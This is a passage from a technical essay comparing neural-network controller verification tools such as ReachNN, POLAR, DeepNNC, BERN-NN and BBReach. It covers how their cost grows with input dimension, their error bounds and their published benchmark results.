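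Only the inputs that vary count towards m. The total number of cells is the product of the number of cells along each input, and an input with a very narrow interval gets only one. Twelve plant states also don't make sampling harder if the network reads only two measurements. But the plant's equations usually link the states, so a variable that starts at one exact value soon takes a range of values.

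The coefficients become a problem later, when Flow* has to substitute the Taylor model of the state into every term of the polynomial. Even at degree 1 in each input, a polynomial in twelve inputs can have 4,096 terms, including the product of all twelve, while a quadratic in twelve variables has only 91. The airplane that made Flow* run out of memory in the 2020 competition had a controller with twelve inputs and six outputs, so it would have needed six such 4,096-term polynomials.

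Several of ReachNN's developers acknowledge this limit in two later papers. *POLAR*, by Huang and colleagues, states that approximating a whole network by sampling its input space does not scale beyond a few input dimensions. *POLAR-Express*, by Wang and colleagues, adds that newer methods, which work through the network layer by layer, have superseded this approach.

### Why a faster processor gains so little

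Each additional input multiplies the work, and a GPU reduces the running time only by a roughly constant factor. In the table, going from two inputs to three multiplies the number of comparisons by 261, from three to four by 304, and from five to six by about 380. ReachNN*'s largest speed-up over ReachNN was a factor of 422, which is enough to offset only one more input.

A faster processor also does little to make the grid finer. With four inputs, a processor 100 times faster allows cells about 3.2 times narrower in the same time, but with twelve inputs the cells are only about 1.5 times narrower.

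Choosing the sample points more cleverly does not help in the worst case, as long as a method knows only the network's values at those points and its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the network returns 0 at every point where the program evaluates it, so that P = 0. If some point of the box is further than δ/L from all the evaluated points, the network could have a cone-shaped spike there, with slope L and a height above δ. Nothing the program knows rules this out. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the balls of radius δ/L around the evaluated points must therefore cover the whole box, which takes at least

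(L·w/δ)^m / V_m

points, where V_m is the volume of the m-dimensional ball of radius 1. For the values in the table, this is about 2 × 10¹¹ points for six inputs and 7 × 10²³ for twelve. ReachNN's uniform grid is wasteful by comparison, but no other arrangement of points would make twelve inputs feasible.

A method can therefore do much better only if the network is easy to approximate or the method uses more information than the network's values and a Lipschitz constant.

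### Sampling where the minimum might be

DeepNNC, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, relies on the network being easy to analyze. It treats the whole closed loop as one function from the initial state to the state at a chosen time, without building a polynomial, and searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable at that time over the initial set. Zhang and colleagues prove that this function has a Lipschitz constant if the plant and the controller do, although the constant can grow exponentially with time.

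With one variable, the search keeps a sorted list of evaluated points. Between neighbouring points a and b, where the function takes the values f(a) and f(b), a function with Lipschitz constant l cannot fall below

R = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − l·(b − a)/2.

The function can only reach R at the point (a + b)/2 + (f(a) − f(b))/(2l). The tool takes the interval with the smallest R, evaluates the function at that point, splits the interval there, and repeats. It stops when the smallest value found is within a tolerance of the smallest R.

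For example, let f(x) = |x − 0.3| on the interval from 0 to 1, with l = 1. The end values are 0.3 and 0.7, so R = 0, at x = 0.3. Since f(0.3) is also 0, the search ends after three evaluations. A uniform grid would need 50 cells to find the minimum to within 0.01. The example is favourable because the slope has magnitude l everywhere, but the search generally makes few evaluations where the function is far above its minimum.

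With several variables, DeepNNC nests one search inside another, so each evaluation for the first variable is a complete search over the others. If every search takes k evaluations, m variables take about k^m evaluations. The growth is still exponential, but k can be far smaller than the hundreds of cells per side in ReachNN's grid. On the benchmark systems, DeepNNC takes about half a second with two state variables, about one second with three and 3.6 seconds with four. Zhang and colleagues list the number of dimensions as one of the two main factors in its speed. Their largest case is an airplane with twelve states, six of which vary at the start. DeepNNC found a violation of the specification in that case, which a single simulated flight could also have shown.

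Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC is on average 768 times faster than ReachNN*. That average depends heavily on system 6, which accounts for about 95% of ReachNN*'s total running time, with a single run of the sigmoid controller accounting for 69%. On the other 17 cases that ReachNN* completed, the ratio of the total times is about 82, and the median ratio over all 21 completed cases is about 120. ReachNN*'s four times for system 6 match those in *POLAR* to the second, so they were probably copied from that paper instead of measured on Zhang and colleagues' own machine.

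Also, DeepNNC's time covers only the reachable set at one chosen moment, whereas ReachNN* computes flowpipes for the whole run, which are needed to prove that the system avoids an unsafe region.

DeepNNC's guarantee is weaker too. It estimates the Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope between evaluated points, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues call the method sound, but their proof holds only if the constant is large enough, and sampled slopes cannot guarantee that. DeepNNC's enclosures are still much tighter than those of ReachNN*. For the sigmoid controller of system 1, its reachable set has an area of 7.8, against 145 for ReachNN*. Simulations from a grid of 1,000 starting states covered an area of 0.3, so DeepNNC's set is probably still much larger than the true one.

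### Approximating one neuron at a time

However many inputs a network has, each neuron applies its activation function to a single number z. POLAR uses this to replace the m-dimensional sampling problem with many one-dimensional ones. At each control step, it takes a Taylor model of the network's inputs and passes it through the network:

1. Multiply the Taylor model by the layer's weights and add the biases, which gives a Taylor model of z for each neuron.
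2. Compute an interval that contains z, and approximate the activation function on that interval by a polynomial in z with an error interval.
3. Substitute the Taylor model of z into this polynomial. Terms above a chosen total degree go into the error interval.
4. Use the result as the input to the next layer.

The one-neuron controller shows the effect. On the unit square, z = x1 + x2 − 1 runs from −1 to 1. The degree-2 Bernstein polynomial of the ReLU on that interval is (z + 1)²/4. Its largest error is its value at the kink, 1/4, so after shifting it down by 1/8 the error is at most 1/8 either way. Substituting z gives

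κ(x) ∈ (x1 + x2)²/4 − 1/8 + [−1/8, 1/8].

This took three evaluations of the ReLU and no grid. ReachNN's polynomial of degree (2, 2) has a largest error of 0.1875, before adding the grid term.

For sigmoid and tanh neurons, POLAR can apply ReachNN's sampled bound to the activation function, which has only one input. If z ranges over an interval of width 2 and the activation function has L = 1, a grid term of 0.001 takes 2,000 samples. A controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons then needs 384,000 samples, whether it has two inputs or twelve. This count is not exactly comparable with ReachNN's, because the neurons' errors add up and later weights can magnify them. Huang and colleagues justify the bound by citing the ReachNN proof for several inputs. That proof has a gap that disappears when there is only one input, so POLAR's bound still holds.

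POLAR also tries a Taylor expansion for each smooth activation function and keeps whichever polynomial gives the smaller error interval after the substitution. Comparing the errors before the substitution could lead it to keep the wrong one. In Huang and colleagues' example with a sigmoid neuron, the Taylor polynomial's error interval is about 0.0003 wide before the substitution and the alternative's is about 0.0005. After substituting a Taylor model of z with an error of ±0.1, the Taylor version's interval is 0.094 wide and the alternative's is 0.051.

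The other main technique limits how much error bounds grow across many layers. Suppose an error lies in a square with half-width 1, and two layers each rotate it by 45 degrees. If the program encloses the rotated square in an upright one after each layer, the half-width grows to 1.41 and then to 2. If it multiplies the two rotations first, the result is a 90-degree rotation, and the half-width stays at 1. POLAR therefore stores each error interval together with the product of the later layers' matrices, and converts it into a plain interval only at the end. Huang and colleagues call errors stored this way symbolic remainders.

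The POLAR paper tests Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders on a simulated quadrotor drone with twelve state variables and a sigmoid controller. With a moderately large initial set and polynomials of total degree 3, symbolic remainders reduced the final error interval from 0.0018 to 0.00022, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduced it only to 0.0017. With both techniques, POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for less than 5% of the neurons, because a Taylor expansion of a smooth function is very accurate on a narrow interval. But with the largest initial set, only the two techniques together, with polynomials of degree 4, completed all 50 control steps.

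### POLAR against ReachNN*

The comparison in *POLAR* is the most informative for ReachNN*, because both tools verified the same networks and the researchers knew ReachNN* well. POLAR ran on one processor core, while ReachNN* had a GPU. The table shows 7 of the 28 cases.

| Problem | State variables | Controller | ReachNN* | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 2 | sigmoid | 12 s | 10 s |
| System 3 | 2 | ReLU | 89 s | 13 s |
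| System 5 | 3 | ReLU | 117 s | 5 s |
| System 6 | 4 | ReLU | 1,130 s | 19 s |
| System 6 | 4 | sigmoid | 13,350 s | 30 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | tanh | Unknown | 312 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid | Not applicable | 1,271 s |

POLAR was faster than ReachNN* on all 20 small cases that ReachNN* proved, by a median factor of about 6. On system 6 the factor ranged from 59 to 445. ReachNN* has no result for the quadrotor because it accepts only one control output, but the sample counts suggest that it would have failed anyway.

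POLAR-Express adds parallel processing and the exact error formula for ReLU neurons. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other approaches, not including ReachNN*, on problems with up to twelve state variables. Only POLAR-Express proved the quadrotor case, which took it 529 seconds. JuliaReach's enclosures blew up after 25 control steps. Verisig 2.0, a successor to Verisig that also passes Taylor models through the layers, failed during the first step after about five hours. CORA's result was wrong because its sets did not contain the simulated trajectories. Other tools were competitive on the smaller problems. For example, CORA took 1.9 seconds on a six-state attitude control problem, while POLAR-Express took 8.6.

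One of the six approaches combined Flow* with α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for verifying neural networks in isolation, which computed the controller's output range. This combination proved none of the goals, not even those with two state variables, because an output range doesn't show how the control depends on the state.

Running times in such comparisons depend heavily on details other than the algorithm. For networks without ReLU units, single-core POLAR-Express uses the same algorithm as POLAR, and both papers report using the same type of machine. But the cruise control problem took 312 seconds in *POLAR* and 4.5 seconds in *POLAR-Express*. The difference must come from settings, programming improvements or changes to the problem, and it is larger than many of the speed-ups that papers in this field report for new algorithms.

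Even the problems can change between papers. *POLAR* lists four controllers on systems 3 to 5 as proved by both POLAR and ReachNN*, but *POLAR-Express* lists all four as disproved, and at least one other tool gives the same result for each. A proof and a refutation of the same problem cannot both be right. For system 4, the goal box in *POLAR-Express* differs from the one in the paper on BBReach, a later tool, so the benchmark probably changed. The sigmoid controller of system 5, also one of the four, had already received a "No" in 2019, and it remains unclear whether it reaches its original goal.

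The computation POLAR-Express needs also grows with the number of state variables, though more slowly than ReachNN's. A polynomial of total degree k in n variables has at most (n + k)!/(n!·k!) terms. For twelve variables and degree 4, that is 1,820 terms, compared with 244 million for a polynomial of degree 4 in each variable separately. Wang and colleagues still write that current techniques do not scale well to high dimensions, because of the growing number of terms, long control steps and long runs. In *POLAR*, widening the quadrotor's initial set eightfold also raised the time from 270 to 1,271 seconds at degree 4.

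### Polynomial bounds for ReLU networks

BERN-NN, from a group at the University of California, Irvine, also works layer by layer, but it bounds each neuron's output above and below by polynomials in the network's inputs. For the one-neuron controller, with z = x1 + x2 − 1 as before, the upper polynomial is (z + 1)²/4 and the best quadratic lower one is (z² + z)/2. The gap between them is (1 − z²)/4, which at the kink is 1/4, the same as the width of POLAR's error interval. The gap shrinks to zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas POLAR's interval has the same width everywhere.

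The tool stores each polynomial through its Bernstein coefficients, the numbers that multiply the binomial weights. The smallest and largest coefficients bound the polynomial, so the tool can bound the output without sampling or optimisation.

This removes the sampling grid, but the number of coefficients still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A full array of Bernstein coefficients has one dimension for each network input, and its size along each dimension is the degree plus one. With quadratic bounds for the ReLU, the degree doubles at every layer. After three hidden layers it is 8, so each polynomial has up to 6,561 coefficients for four inputs and 282 billion for twelve.

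*BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, replaces these arrays with two-dimensional ones to save memory. This can work because each Bernstein coefficient of a single product, such as x1²·x2·x3, is itself a product with one factor per input. Three short lists of factors therefore determine the whole array for x1²·x2·x3. For a sum of such products, the storage grows with the number of terms times the number of inputs. The number of terms can still grow quickly, since squaring a sum of t terms gives up to t(t + 1)/2 terms.

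Fatnassi and colleagues also choose the lower polynomial to minimise the area between it and the ReLU, whereas the original BERN-NN shifted the upper polynomial down until it lay below the ReLU. On the interval from −1 to 1, this halves the area from 1/3 to 1/6. They report tighter bounds and faster computation than both the original BERN-NN and the linear and convex methods behind the winner of the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The results are for networks outside a control loop, so they don't show how the method would compare with ReachNN* inside one.

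### Training the network to be easy to verify

A controller can be designed so that it doesn't need to be approximated. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* presents BBReach, which divides the state space into cells before training. A fixed first layer replaces each state with the boundaries of its cell, so the controller's output is constant within each cell. One evaluation therefore gives the exact control for every state in the cell.

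To verify the closed loop, BBReach cuts the current set along the cell boundaries, evaluates the network once per piece, and integrates the plant with a constant control for each piece. It then merges neighbouring boxes to keep their number manageable. The size and type of the network hardly matter, since BBReach only evaluates it. The controller jumps at the cell boundaries, so it has no Lipschitz constant and ReachNN could not analyse it.

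The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but it depends on the cell width rather than on L/δ. A box that is five cells wide in every input has 25 cells for two inputs and 15,625 for six. The cells can often be coarse. On system 3, they were 0.2 wide, twice the width of the initial box. In the worst case, the number of reachable states can still explode.

BBReach is reportedly up to 2,500 times faster than ReachNN* on one core, and up to 22,000 times faster on 20 cores. For systems 1 to 5, each with four networks, the ratios above 1,000 all come from cases that ReachNN* failed to verify. The largest is from a run on system 3 that took ReachNN* 10,321 seconds and ended without a proof. On the 11 cases that ReachNN* did verify, BBReach was 3 to 245 times faster with 20 cores. With one core, its median speedup was about 13 times, but ReachNN* was about twice as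 fast in two cases. ReachNN* used 32 processor cores, apparently without a GPU.

The tools also verified different controllers, since BBReach's networks had the additional layer and ReachNN*'s did not. The comparison is fair for someone who is about to train a controller and wants to prove it safe, because the new layer added at most 8 seconds of training and the controllers earned similar rewards, but it is irrelevant for someone who has to verify an existing network.

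DeepBern-Nets are another family of networks for new controllers. Their activation functions are Bernstein polynomials with coefficients learned in training. Each neuron is therefore a polynomial, so there is no approximation error to bound by sampling. As in BERN-NN, the coefficients bound the output, and a short calculation gives the coefficients for any narrower interval.

The same idea gives linear bounds. The activation z² on the interval from 0 to 1 has Bernstein coefficients 0, 0 and 1. The line from the first coefficient to the last has the values 0, 0.5 and 1 at the corresponding grid points. The differences are 0, −0.5 and 0, so z² lies between z − 0.5 and z. Splitting the interval in half and repeating the calculation with the same slope raises the lower bound to z − 0.25, the highest possible with that slope.

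*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses such bounds to work backwards from a set of outputs. It computes an inner set of inputs that are all guaranteed to lead to those outputs, and an outer set that contains every input that does. In tests on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, no run took longer than 176 seconds, but the results became loose for the largest networks. In one group of experiments, the inner set covered only 2% to 14% of the true set.

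Albool and Shoukry's control example is HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. To combine the plant with the controller, they replaced the simulator with a linear model around a recorded run. They state that their certificates cover up to 20 control steps of that linear model but do not cover the simulator. The example has many more dimensions than ReachNN could handle, but the problem is easier because the plant is linear, whereas ReachNN uses Flow* to enclose the nonlinear plant. They did not compare their method with ReachNN*.

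### What whole-network approximation still offers

ReachNN needs only the network's values and a Lipschitz constant, so it applies to controllers that the layer-by-layer tools do not accept. POLAR-Express, for example, handles feedforward networks with continuous activation functions. A controller that runs two networks and uses the larger output has a Lipschitz constant no greater than the larger of the two networks' constants, so ReachNN could handle it. ReachNN could also verify a controller whose owner keeps the weights secret, if the owner supplies a trustworthy Lipschitz constant.

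The error bound also applies to the whole network, so errors do not accumulate from layer to layer. For a given L, the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of neurons, whereas POLAR must propagate a Taylor model for each one. In principle, this favours ReachNN for very large networks with two or three inputs.

The published results don't show an advantage for ReachNN on large networks, probably because the layer-by-layer algorithm gives them larger Lipschitz constants L. In the BBReach experiments on system 3, going from two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons to three of 100 raised ReachNN*'s time from 69 to 10,321 seconds, and the larger case ended without a proof. POLAR verified a network of the larger size in 14 seconds. To benefit from a method that doesn't depend directly on network size, ReachNN would need a much tighter Lipschitz constant than the product of norms.
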